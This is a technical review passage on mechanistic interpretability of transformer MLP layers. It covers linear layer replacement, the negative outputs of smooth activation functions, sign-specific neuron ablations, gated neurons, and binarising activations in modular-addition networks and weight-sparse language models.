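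Fine-tuning can hide this damage. After Balogh fine-tuned the model with the four maps in place, its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 10.2% lower than the original's. He concludes that the nonlinear layers had been "actively harmful", but his control is evidence against this. With further training, the version with four maps reached 13.5% below the original, while fine-tuning the ordinary model reached 14.8%. Only a version that learned to mix the maps with the real layers did better, at 17.3%. In a similar control by Whipp on one early layer of GPT-2 Small, fine-tuning the linear map lowered perplexity by 6.9 points, and fine-tuning the original layer lowered it by 20.7. Most of the improvement therefore comes from adapting to Wikipedia text.

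Larger replacements do better when researchers choose layers that change the residual stream least. *ReplaceMe* (Shopkhoev, Ali et al., 2025) replaced a run of whole blocks, making up a quarter of Llama 2 7B, with one linear map. Without retraining, the model kept 92.5% of its average benchmark score. That average overstates how well the model held up, because it includes a three-way classification test on which the model scored 33%, about chance, both before and after the replacement. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, its score fell from 71.3 to 59.4.

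### A good fit is not the same as a low cost

The share of variance explained (R²) is often a poor guide to the increase in perplexity. The table shows R² and the increase, in points of perplexity, for three of the 12 layers in each of Whipp's models, with layers numbered from 0. GPT-2's perplexity started at about 64. The third model, llama-160m, has gated MLP layers.

| Layer | GPT-2 Small | Pythia-160M | llama-160m |
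|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79, +2.6 | 0.92, +52 | 0.96, +76 |
| 1 | 0.95, +1.1 | 0.45, +63 | 0.47, +19 |
| 10 | 0.67, +5.5 | 0.86, +12 | 0.56, +8.8 |

The first layer of llama-160m is 96% linear by R², yet replacing it with a linear map ruins the model. One reason is that R² gives the most weight to the directions in which the output varies most, and these may not be the ones that later layers use. Salfati kept only the eight directions of greatest variance in the middle of GPT-2's residual stream. They held about 95% of the variance, but perplexity rose from 47 to 3,441.

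A single direction can also dominate the score. In layer 2 of GPT-2 Small, the linear map explains 99.6% of the total variance but only 16% of the variance in the median output coordinate. In the first layer of Pythia-160M, the figures are 92% and 89%, so the linear map fits many more of that layer's output coordinates well.

Scores that include the residual stream are higher still. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) reported a linearity of 0.99 between the vectors before and after a block. The score fell considerably when they subtracted the incoming vector from the outgoing one. If a block adds a vector a tenth as long as the incoming one, the added vector accounts for only about 1% of the squared length, so a map that copies its input scores about 0.99 regardless of what the block computes.

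### Why GPT-2 and Pythia differ

Whipp's fits show that, among the smallest models, Pythia-160M is more linear than GPT-2 Small, with an average R² over all 12 layers of 0.79 compared with 0.57. Balogh describes GPT-2 as the more linear of the two families. GPT-2 instead differs from Pythia in that small errors in a layer's output harm its performance less.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) found the same difference when they deleted layers outright. They suspect this is because GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which encourages a network to keep spare copies of information, and because each GPT-2 layer holds fewer of the model's parameters. Garcia (2026) reports in *No Free Swap* that the later layers of Pythia-410M can amplify a disturbance from earlier ones.

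The order of computation, Balogh's preferred explanation, can't by itself account for the difference between GPT-2 and Pythia. In GPT-2, attention runs first and the MLP receives its result, whereas in Pythia both receive the same input, which may leave more of the nonlinear computation to Pythia's MLP. But llama-160m also runs attention first, and replacing its first MLP layer did more damage than replacing Pythia-160M's.

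Lad and colleagues point out that Pythia's first MLP layer receives information about the current token only, so it works like a lookup table with one entry per token. The linear map's error in this layer must therefore depend only on the token, even if the resulting harm depends on context. Balogh's claim that token identity is irrelevant can't hold for this error. The size of the harm is uncertain because the reported figures are hard to reconcile. Balogh reports that perplexity rises by 16.9% when a linear map replaces the first MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Whipp reports a rise of 52 points, which would be that small a percentage only if the starting perplexity were above 300.

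Whipp concludes that linearity is "learned, not architectural", because two GELU models of the same width and depth differ so much in how linear they are. That difference rules out the activation function as the sole cause, but the models also differ in computation order, position encoding, training data and dropout. Training several copies of each design on the same data would separate these factors.

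### What a near-linear layer says about its neurons

Gates don't have to come in cancelling pairs for a linear map to fit a layer well. Belrose and Rigg derive the best map for normally distributed inputs:

W = W_out · D · W_in

D is a diagonal matrix in which each neuron's entry is the average slope of its activation function over the inputs it receives. A ReLU has slope 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, so its entry is the fraction of inputs that turn it on. The linear map therefore replaces a gate that is open 30% of the time with a constant factor of 0.3.

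How well this works for a single ReLU neuron depends on how often it is on:

| Share of inputs for which the neuron is on | Variance that a straight line explains |
|---|---|
| 97% | 99% |
| 50% | 73% |
| 3% | 11% |

All three neurons are equally sharp gates. If a layer's neurons are each on half the time and their contributions don't interact, a linear map fits the layer with an R² of 0.73, higher than for most layers of GPT-2 Small. For GELU, any neuron whose pre-activations are spread symmetrically around zero has an average slope of one half. This is true of a neuron with a standard deviation of 0.1, which never leaves the range where the gate is half open, and of one with a standard deviation of 10, which constantly switches on and off.

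A layer could be nearly linear because its neurons stay on, because their pre-activations stay close to zero, or because they switch on and off in ways that cancel out. It could also contribute so little that any substitute would do. Balogh attributes the near-linearity to GELU being nearly straight over most of its range, with averaging over thousands of neurons smoothing out the rest. But a neuron whose input moves between GELU's two straight parts is not linear, and averaging helps only if the neurons' linear parts reinforce one another more than their deviations from linearity do.

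Telling these cases apart requires a measurement on each neuron. A researcher could fit a straight line to each neuron's activation as a function of its pre-activation and record the slope and the deviation r_j. With v_j as the neuron's output weights, the ratio

C = E‖Σ_j r_j·v_j‖² / Σ_j E[r_j²]·‖v_j‖²

compares the deviation of the whole layer with the sum of its neurons' separate deviations. It is close to 1 if the deviations are unrelated and close to 0 if they cancel. Deleting the layer, or fixing its output at the mean, then shows how much the model needs it.

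| Cause of the good fit | Line for each neuron | C | Deleting the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons stay on | Fits well, slope near 1 | Not informative | Harmful |
| Pre-activations stay near zero | Fits well, slope near 0.5 | Not informative | Harmful |
| Switching neurons cancel | Fits badly | Well below 1 | Harmful |
| Layer contributes little | Any | Any | Nearly harmless |

Two papers cover parts of this measurement. *From Alexnet to Transformers* (2023) defines an affinity score for how close an activation function is to a straight line on the inputs it actually receives. *Accelerating Large Language Models through Partially Linear Feed-Forward Network* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fitted a separate line to each neuron's most common range of pre-activations and computed the real activation outside that range. The errors of these lines differed by a factor of almost 1,000 between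 neurons within a layer of Falcon-7B, a GELU model. Using a single line for all neurons reduced the model's accuracy on LAMBADA from 75% to zero.

Hu and colleagues describe the pre-activations as highly concentrated, because 65% of them fall within about a fifth of each neuron's total range. But 20,000 samples from a normal distribution would have 65% of their values within about 23% of their range. The 65% figure also doesn't show whether the range where most values fall includes GELU's bend.

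Neurons that stay on are unlikely to be the general explanation for GPT-2, since most pre-activations were negative in the similar model that Shvetsov and colleagues studied. Balogh suggests that cancellation occurs in the last layer when its seven usually-on neurons are all on, but he infers this from the layer's small output, which small activations could also produce.

Garcia provides more direct evidence that some layers contribute little. Deleting whole blocks of GPT-2 Medium, including attention, raised perplexity by only 5.1% for layer 5 and 5.4% for layer 15. Balogh's linear maps raise perplexity by up to 3% in this part of the model, so much of their apparent success may reflect how little these layers matter. Garcia also replaced one block's weights with a copy of its neighbour's. For 22 of the 23 adjacent pairs, this changed the model's predictions only slightly, even though the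 copied block is as nonlinear as the one it replaced.

A linear map can capture some of what the last block of Mistral 7B contributes to prediction. Salfati found that replacing the whole block with a linear map raised perplexity by 1.71 points. Removing only the block's MLP layer raised it by 3.05, and fixing that layer's output at its mean raised it by 4.51.

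## What smooth activation functions do with negative inputs

A ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero when its pre-activation is negative, so it acts as a gate that is fully off. GELU and SiLU neurons output small negative numbers instead. Researchers have often ignored these outputs. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* quotes earlier work that described GELU as "essentially the same activation as a ReLU". This approximation is reasonable for most individual neurons, but in two of three large language models tested, removing only the negative values of 1% of the neurons lowered scores on a grammar test almost to chance.

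The issue affects most current models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) surveyed 18 language models and found that all of them use smooth activation functions.

### How small outputs can matter

SiLU multiplies z by sigmoid(z). Its negative outputs are larger than GELU's and fade more slowly:

| z | GELU(z) | SiLU(z) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.154 | −0.189 |
| −1 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
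| −2 | −0.046 | −0.238 |
| −3 | −0.004 | −0.142 |
| −5 | almost 0 | −0.033 |

The outputs of smooth activation functions vary across negative inputs, so they can carry information. When a GELU neuron's pre-activation moves from −1 to −3, its output changes by about 0.15, although the neuron is off at both values under the binary gate interpretation. The layer multiplies this output by the neuron's output weights, so if the weights are large, a difference of 0.15 can noticeably change the residual stream.

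Small outputs also add up. Suppose 2,500 neurons each output −0.1 and have output vectors of length 1 in unrelated directions. The sum of their contributions has a length of about 0.1 × √2500 = 5, the same as the contribution of one neuron with an activation of 5. However, this sum gives later layers information about the input only if it varies between tokens, since otherwise it acts as a constant.

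Pre-activations are often well below zero. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained several copies of a GELU model with the architecture of GPT-2 Small. In three of them, 60% to 62% of pre-activations were below −0.75, where GELU has its minimum. Below that point, a higher pre-activation gives a lower output.

This reversal makes it harder to say which inputs a neuron responds to. Oskin ranked tokens by average pre-activation and by average activation, then compared the tops of the two lists. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 67% for the top eight tokens and 55% for the top 32. When he applied softplus, a smooth function that rises everywhere, to the same pre-activations, agreement was at least 96%.

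Large differences between negative pre-activations can still nearly vanish in the output. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a neuron whose pre-activation averages −2, rises to between 3.5 and 3.9 on verbs of speech such as "whispered", and falls to about −7 on "is" and "are". GELU maps −7 to about 0 and −2 to about −0.05, so later layers receive very little of the difference between "is" and an average word.

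### Neurons with unusually distributed pre-activations

To find out whether language models use their negative pre-activations, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, studied what they call Wasserstein neurons. These are the neurons whose pre-activations are furthest from a normal distribution. For each neuron, they recorded the pre-activations on Wikipedia text, rescaled them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and calculated the Wasserstein distance (WD) to the standard normal distribution. In its most common form, this is the average distance the values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other:

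WD = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(u) − Φ⁻¹(u)| du

Here F⁻¹(u) is the value that a share u of the rescaled pre-activations fall below, and Φ⁻¹(u) is the same for the normal distribution. A neuron with normally distributed pre-activations has a distance of 0. A perfect two-state neuron that took each value half the time would have a distance of about 0.54, so a large distance is not evidence against reading a neuron as a gate.

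Kong and colleagues also measured mapping difficulty (MD), which is high when a neuron gives very different pre-activations to similar inputs. For random pairs of inputs x_i and x_j with pre-activations z_i and z_j, it is the average of

(|z_i − z_j| / median difference in z) / (‖x_i − x_j‖ / largest distance between inputs)

The two measures mostly pick out the same neurons. In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 67% to 83% of the neurons in the top 1% by either measure were in the top 1% by both. But both measures describe the neuron before its activation function, so neither shows how much of a difference reaches the rest of the network.

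### Removing only the negative values

Kong and colleagues used a sign-specific ablation to test whether neurons are inert when they are "off", meaning that their pre-activation z is negative. In every MLP layer, they replaced z with max(z, 0) for selected neurons and left everything else unchanged, so those neurons output exactly zero whenever z was negative. If "off" neurons were inert, the ablation would have no effect.

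They compared the Wasserstein neurons with two controls. In the first, they made the same change to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. In the second, they made it to the neurons closest to a normal distribution, adding more until perplexity had risen as much as it did with the Wasserstein neurons. The second control helps separate damage to particular abilities from general damage.

Changing the top 2% of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and the top 5% in Qwen3 8B, doubled perplexity. Changing random neurons had far less effect. Matching the damage from the top 1% required changing roughly 20% of the least unusual neurons in Qwen, 35% in Llama and 50% in Mistral.

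The researchers then used two grammar tests, BLiMP and TSE, which consist of pairs of nearly identical sentences. A model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. BLiMP covers a wide range of constructions, while TSE covers only subject-verb agreement, reflexive pronouns such as "themselves", and words such as "ever" that usually need a negative context. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with an average for eight other tests of science, reading, common sense and truthfulness.

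| Model | Test | Unchanged | Top 1% Wasserstein neurons | Perplexity-matched control | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| | Eight others | 73.8 | 69.9 | 63.3 | 73.9 |
| Mistral 7B | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| | Eight others | 73.2 | 72.3 | 65.1 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |
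| | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| | Eight others | 74.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 | 74.8 |

On TSE, Llama and Mistral fell by about 30 points, almost to chance, while Qwen lost only 6. BLiMP scores fell by just 2 to 5 points, and in Llama and Qwen this was no more than the average fall on the eight other tests. The evidence that the damage is specific to grammar therefore comes mainly from TSE.

Kong and colleagues describe a double dissociation, in which the Wasserstein neurons matter most for grammar and the least unusual neurons matter most for other abilities. The results for Llama and Mistral support this, because the matched control left grammar almost intact but lowered scores on the other tests by 8 to 11 points. In Qwen, however, both interventions lowered the average on the other tests by about 2 points.

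The overall BLiMP score is an average over 67 sets of sentence pairs, so its small drop may hide larger drops on some sets. In Llama, errors increased most for ellipsis (leaving out words that the reader can fill in) and subject-verb agreement. The early layers were the most sensitive. On ordinary text, the extra loss relative to the matched control was on determiners, punctuation, auxiliaries and particles rather than on nouns or main verbs.

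### An "off" value other than zero

These results show that a small group of neurons still affects the model when "off". They also suggest that most neurons each have little effect when negative, because changing a random 1% of them moved no score in the table by more than 0.3 points. The negative values of these ordinary neurons do matter in combination, since Llama lost about 10 points on the eight other tests when the matched control changed 40% of its neurons.

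Setting a neuron's negative values to zero removes their average as well as the differences among them, and later layers may depend on that average even if it carries no information. The ablation therefore does not show that the differences matter. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-0.6B. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27% on questions about capital cities. Replacing their activations with their averages on other capital questions had almost no effect.

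A better test would replace each negative output with the neuron's average negative output. If the model still worked, each neuron could have a single, nonzero off value; otherwise, each would need several.

Kong and colleagues also reversed the sign of the negative outputs without changing their size. Doing this to the top 2% of neurons raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277, more than setting the same neurons' positive values to zero did. They conclude that the negative sign itself carries essential information. But changing an output from −0.2 to 0.2 moves it twice as far as setting it to zero, so we should expect it to do somewhat more damage.

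*The Sign Code* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment with the same problem. Reversing the signs of a random 20% of activations in image classifiers, including ones with GELU and SiLU, reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing. But this changed positive activations as well as negative ones, and turning a 5 into −5 gives later layers a value that a GELU neuron can never produce.

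In the Wasserstein neurons, removing the positive values did more damage than removing the negative ones, so even these neurons transmit more through their positive side. This is the side that counts as "on" when a neuron is interpreted as a binary gate.

A model may also be able to learn without negative outputs, even if removing them after training damages it. Oskin trained versions of his GPT-2-sized model with sigmoid and softplus, which never output a negative number, and their perplexity was within the range of his successful GELU models. A ReLU version's perplexity was about 10% worse, which he attributes to ReLU outputting zero for every negative input and so discarding the differences among them. This suggests that preserving those differences matters more than making the outputs negative, although he also changed the attention layers in all three versions.

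Work on large positive values points to the same kind of adaptation, in which networks seem to use whatever part of the activation function is available during training. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) reports that suppressing the large positive gate values of trained models made them worse, but small models trained with a gate that falls again after a peak performed within about 0.1% of the usual design.

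### Evidence from a GELU model

The three models in the table use SiLU, whose negative outputs are larger in magnitude than GELU's. For GELU, Kong and colleagues mainly use Pythia 1.4B. They took 1,000 random pairs of tokens and found the ten pairs that neuron 5176 in the second MLP layer separated most, relative to how similar the inputs were. Most were pairs of function words, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the ten pairs, the neuron's pre-activations were negative for both tokens.

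With GELU, two negative pre-activations give distinct outputs only if at least one is fairly close to zero. Pre-activations of −3 and −7, for example, give almost the same output. Kong and colleagues report that an appreciable difference remained after GELU for this neuron. Other neurons in the same layer separated "and", numbers or punctuation from other tokens.

Pairs with two negative values made up at least 30% of the most separated pairs in every layer of the model except the first. In Llama, pairs with one positive and one negative value were more common.

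Kong and colleagues also applied the ablation to Pythia at successive points in training, this time to 5% of the neurons. As these neurons' distributions became less normal, removing their negative values caused more errors on both grammar tests. The two controls showed little or no such trend. This is causal evidence that a GELU model uses negative values, but the ablation covered five times the share of neurons in the table above. The trend doesn't prove that the unusual distributions caused the dependence, since both could develop during training.

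In GELU models, negative values probably affect the prediction more through later layers than directly. Oskin identified the components that contributed most directly to each predicted token. None of these components had negative activations in GPT-2, and only 4% did in his own GELU model.

He also found a case where a negative "off" output was useful. He edited single neurons to promote a chosen token after a particular trigger token, with a threshold to keep them off elsewhere. The edit promoted the token after the trigger and not elsewhere in 75% of attempts with GELU and 8% with ReLU. Away from the trigger, the GELU neuron's small negative output slightly lowered the chosen token's score, whereas a ReLU neuron can only raise the score or leave it unchanged. When he cancelled the remaining output, GELU's success rate fell to 67% and ReLU's rose to 36%.

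### Four sign combinations in gated neurons

Llama, Mistral and Qwen also have gated MLP layers, unlike GPT-2 and Pythia. They use SwiGLU, which *Prox* (2026) describes as the most widely adopted gated design in current language models. For an input x, a neuron's activation is

SiLU(w_gate · x) · (w_in · x)

The first weighted sum sets the gate, and the second is the signal. Gemma uses GELU in place of SiLU.

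The gate never goes below about −0.28, but the second sum has no such limit. If the gate's sum is −2 and the second sum is −10, the activation is −0.238 × −10 = 2.4. A gate that counts as off can therefore let a substantial signal through with its sign reversed. The sign of the activation depends on both sums:

| Gate's sum | Second sum | Gate after SiLU | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.7 |
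| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.7 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.54 |
| −1 | −2 | −0.27 | 0.54 |

This may also explain the damage in the experiments of Kong and colleagues. If a gate stays at −0.2, the neuron outputs −0.2 times its second sum, which still varies with the input. Setting the gate to zero removes that signal. A gated neuron could therefore transmit information while "off" even if its gate has only one off value.

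Negative activations are also much more common in gated models. Oskin found that 48% of the components that contributed most to a prediction in Llama-3.2-1B had negative activations, as did 47% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. When he used only the output weights to predict the effect of amplifying one of these negative components, he was right just 4% of the time in Llama and 11% in Qwen, because a negative activation subtracts the output vector instead of adding it. When he took the sign into account, his predictions for all components were right 96% to 97% of the time.

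*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool that shows example texts for each of the four sign combinations. Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B, an open language model, on more than 20 million tokens and recorded how often each neuron had each combination, and its strongest activations.

One neuron in the last layer has output weights that promote the word "again". Both of its sums are positive when the model's current prediction points away from "again". The text examples for the four combinations were quite different:

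| Gate's sum | Second sum | Pattern in the strongest examples |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | None found |
| Positive | Negative | The next word is often an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead" |
| Negative | Positive | None found |
| Negative | Negative | "Again" is often a plausible next word, as after "once" |

The clearest pattern appears when both sums are negative. The activation is then positive but small, and it strengthens a prediction of "again" that the model was already making. Labelling the neuron "off" whenever its gate is negative would miss this case, as would looking only at the neuron's strongest activations overall.

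The example shows that a single on/off label can hide a readable function. It does not show how common this is, because Gerstner and Schütze chose a neuron they expected to be interpretable. They also did not ablate it, so they have not shown how much its small activation changes the prediction.

Their earlier study, *Understanding Gated Neurons*, compared the weights of neurons in 12 models and found that w_gate and w_in are usually close to perpendicular, which suggests that the two sums often play different parts. In one common type of neuron, which they call conditional enrichment, the output vector is similar to w_in, so the neuron strengthens a direction already in the residual stream when the gate's condition holds. For example, the gate might detect whether the next word should be a verb, while the second sum measures how strongly the residual stream favours "review" as the next word.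 If the gate is clearly positive, the neuron reinforces the current tendency towards or away from "review". If the gate is slightly negative, the neuron weakens that tendency. If the gate is very negative, the neuron does almost nothing.

The two sums can also detect the same concept in different ways, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, a concept points along (1, 1), and the neuron has w_gate = (1, 0) and w_in = (0, 1). The weight vectors are perpendicular, but both overlap with the concept. The activation is strongly positive only when both coordinates are, which is a narrower condition than a single weighted sum could test. An open gate therefore meets only half of the condition for a strong positive activation.

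## What is lost when activations are reduced to two values

Setting a neuron's negative outputs to zero still lets its positive outputs vary. Binarisation is the stronger claim that a network can run with one fixed "on" value and one fixed "off" value for each neuron. Few researchers have tested this directly. Balogh compared on/off states with full activations in GPT-2 Small, but only as inputs to a separate classifier. Lakshminarayanan and Singh kept trained gates but retrained the weights.

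In a small ReLU network that adds numbers, reducing activations to on/off values loses the answer if the threshold is zero, though a higher threshold could preserve it. In small language models with very few connections, the effect seems to depend on whether an activation records that something is present or how much of it there is.

### How a ReLU network adds numbers on a circle

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock. With the 59 numbers from 0 to 58, 40 + 30 is 11. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons that gives the right answer for all 3,481 pairs of these numbers. They held its attention weights constant, so the MLP layer essentially receives the average of the two numbers' vectors.

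The network places the numbers around a circle, with a at the angle ka. Here k is 2π/59 times a whole number called the frequency, and the network uses four frequencies: 12, 18, 21 and 22. Apart from a scale factor, a neuron with phase φ has the pre-activation

½·cos(ka − φ) + ½·cos(kb − φ) = cos(k(a − b)/2) · cos(s − φ), where s = k(a + b)/2

To score a candidate answer c, the network must compute cos(k(a + b) − kc), which is largest when c is correct. This score is a wave in 2s, but the pre-activation is a wave in s, so the MLP layer has to double the angle.

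Yip and colleagues found that each neuron's output weights are also a wave, with almost exactly twice the neuron's input phase. The phases of neurons with the same frequency are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons' contributions therefore approximates an integral, with each neuron supplying one rectangle under the curve:

∫ ReLU(cos(s − φ)) · cos(2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(2s), for φ from −π to π

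To derive this, let θ = φ − s. ReLU(cos θ) equals cos θ when θ is between −π/2 and π/2 and is zero elsewhere. The other factor is

cos(2s + 2θ) = cos(2s)·cos(2θ) − sin(2s)·sin(2θ)

The sine term cancels because it has opposite signs at θ and −θ, leaving cos(2s) times the integral of cos θ · cos(2θ) from −π/2 to π/2. The integrand equals (cos θ + cos 3θ)/2, so the integral is (2 − 2/3)/2 = 2/3. Output weights of sin(2φ) give (2/3)·sin(2s) in the same way, and a mixture of the two sets of weights can score any candidate.

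The factor cos(k(a − b)/2) is the same for every neuron with a given frequency. If it is positive, it only scales the result. If it is negative, it has the same effect as moving s by half a turn, which leaves cos(2s) unchanged.

### An approximation with eight neurons

Eight neurons with evenly spaced phases give a total fairly close to the exact value. At s = 0, only the neuron at φ = 0 contributes, with an activation and output weight of 1. The neurons at 45° on either side are on but have output weights of zero, and the other five have activations of zero. Each neuron represents a rectangle of width 2π/8, so the total is 0.785, compared with the exact value of 0.667. With 16 neurons, it is 0.693.

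In the trained network, the error was 3% to 5% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. Yip and colleagues trained 150 more networks from other random seeds. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. Within those 100, all the measured errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies. The account therefore fits many of the networks but not all. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with waves of this kind and random phases gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the network widens.

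### Why on/off values lose the answer

Now suppose each neuron outputs 1 when its pre-activation is above zero and 0 otherwise. The table shows the eight neurons' original activations at two values of s that are half a turn apart. Both values should give the same answer, since cos(40°) = cos(400°).

| Phase φ | Output weight cos(2φ) | Activation at s = 20° | Activation at s = 200° |
|---|---|---|---|
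| 0° | 1 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 45° | 0 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 90° | −1 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 135° | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 180° | 1 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 225° | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 270° | −1 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 315° | 0 | 0.42 | 0 |

With the original activations, the weighted sum is 0.94 − 0.34 = 0.60 in both columns. On/off values reduce it to 1 − 1 = 0 in both because they erase the difference between 0.94 and 0.34, which carried the signal.

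No other choice of output weights would help. Each on/off value is one half plus or minus one half, and moving s by half a turn reverses that sign for every neuron. A weighted sum of these values therefore changes from C + D to C − D, where C comes from the constant halves and D from the signed halves. But cos(2s) is the same at both points, so a sum that matched it would need D to be zero everywhere. The sum would then be constant, while cos(2s) varies with s.

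The trained network's inputs include such reversals. For 5 + 5, the factor cos(k(a − b)/2) is 1 at every frequency. For 7 + 3, it is negative at all four frequencies, so every neuron that is on for 5 + 5 is off for 7 + 3, and vice versa, although both sums are 10. For any candidate answer, the scores from these two inputs add up to a fixed total. The inputs 6 + 6 and 8 + 4 are also exact opposites, so their scores add up to the same total. The total for 10 must be larger than the total for 12 to get 5 + 5 and 7 + 3 both right, but smaller to get 6 + 6 and 8 + 4 both right. Counting all such conflicts shows that no linear read-out of the on/off values could be right for more than about 58% of the pairs.

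An experiment on a similar network supports this reasoning. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a ReLU network without biases to add numbers modulo 23, then replaced the ReLU with other activation functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, x² and x⁴, which give the same output for x and −x. It fell to about 4%, roughly the rate for random guessing, with x and x³, which change sign when x does.

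ReLU works because it is the sum of x/2 and |x|/2, and the absolute value produces the doubling. A step function is one half plus half the sign of x, so apart from the constant it is an odd function, like x and x³. He and colleagues did not test a step function itself.

### Biases and second waves in trained networks

The argument assumes that every neuron has zero bias and a single frequency. A neuron with a bias is on for slightly more or less than half the circle, so the on/off values no longer cancel exactly. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, measured biases in ReLU networks trained to add the numbers from 0 to 96. After correcting for any constant offset in the input weights, the average bias was 0.009, about 1% of the largest pre-activations. In a network of cosine waves with a bias of that relative size, on/off values would recover cos(2s) with a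 factor of about 0.02 instead of 0.67, so assuming zero bias introduces little error.

The single-frequency assumption is less secure. In the network of Yip and colleagues, the main wave explains more than 96% of the variance in most neurons' pre-activations, but the remainder could still include another wave with up to a fifth of the main wave's amplitude. The largest additional wave usually has twice the main frequency, so it already contains the doubled angle. It helps the network by strengthening the right answer where cos(k(a − b)/2) is close to zero and the main wave gives only a weak signal.

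On/off values from the trained network would therefore contain a small cos(2s) component. A fixed read-out would have difficulty using it because its sign varies with a − b, but the network might still exceed the 58% limit. Running the network on two-valued activations would show how much accuracy it keeps.

### A threshold above zero

The cancellation also depends on using ReLU's own threshold. If a neuron counts as on only when cos θ exceeds τ, it is on for angles up to α = arccos(τ) on either side of its peak, and the integral becomes

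∫ cos(2θ) dθ = sin(2α), for θ from −α to α

At τ = 0, α is 90° and the result is zero. At τ = 0.5, α is 60° and the result is 0.87, so the on/off values contain cos(2s). When the factor cos(k(a − b)/2) is between −0.5 and 0.5, no neuron with that frequency reaches the 0.5 threshold, and the network has to rely on its other frequencies.

Swaroop's networks come close to using such a threshold. Their input weights are almost square waves, which jump between about −0.45 and 0.45 instead of varying smoothly. One weight depends on the first number and another on the second, so a neuron has only a few common states:

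| Weight for a | Weight for b | Pre-activation | ReLU output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.45 | −0.45 | about 0 | about 0 |
| −0.45 | 0.45 | about 0 | about 0 |
| −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.9 | 0 |

The neuron computes an AND, since it is clearly on only if both numbers fall in the positive half of its wave. A threshold of 0.45 separates the first row from the rest. With a threshold of zero, the neuron's state in the two middle rows would depend on the tiny bias.

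Swaroop then replaced the input weights of trained networks with perfect square waves and the output weights with perfect cosines. The modified networks, whose hidden activations are all either 0 or 2, scored 99.92% on pairs held out from training, compared with 99.98% for the originals. This shows that two-valued neurons can add numbers almost perfectly, but it is not quite a test of the binarisation claim because the output weights changed as well.

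Among the ReLU networks that Swaroop built from scratch, those with square input waves were more accurate than those with cosine waves at every width tested. With 64 neurons, the square-wave networks were right on 44% of pairs and the cosine-wave networks on 37%. Whether the size of an activation matters therefore depends on the solution a network has learned, even when the task and the activation function are the same.

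### Language models with very few connections

The best attempt to run language models on two-valued activations is *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI. They trained models similar to GPT-2 on Python code, and after each training step they set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They did this because a network may be easier to understand if each neuron has only a few dozen connections, as OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains.

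These models use GELU and, at most points, keep only the quarter of activations with the largest absolute values, setting the rest to zero. They need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so they are research tools rather than practical replacements.

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they fixed as much of the model as they could at its mean and looked for the smallest remaining part that could reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation. This part is a circuit whose nodes can be MLP neurons, single coordinates of an attention head's queries, keys or values, or coordinates that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. At any loss, the sparse models' circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in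 a comparable ordinary model.

### Turning every node into a step function

Gao and colleagues then replaced every node in each circuit with a step function:

output = ℓ if x < (ℓ + r)/2, and r otherwise

They gradually replaced the original value with the step during training, blending the two and reducing the original's share until only the step remained. Each node had its own ℓ and r. To choose starting values, they tried cutting the node's range of activations at one quarter, one half and three quarters, averaged the activations on each side, and kept the cut that did the least harm.

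This version of the binarisation claim is easy to satisfy. The "off" value does not have to be zero, so a GELU neuron can keep a small negative output, and the threshold can be set wherever it works best. A neuron in one of Swaroop's networks would probably satisfy this claim.

The average loss still rose from 0.15 to between roughly 0.25 and 0.50, depending on the model. This corresponds to the probability of the right continuation falling from 86% to between roughly 78% and 61%. An even guess between two continuations has a loss of 0.69, so the worst-affected models lost most of their advantage over guessing.

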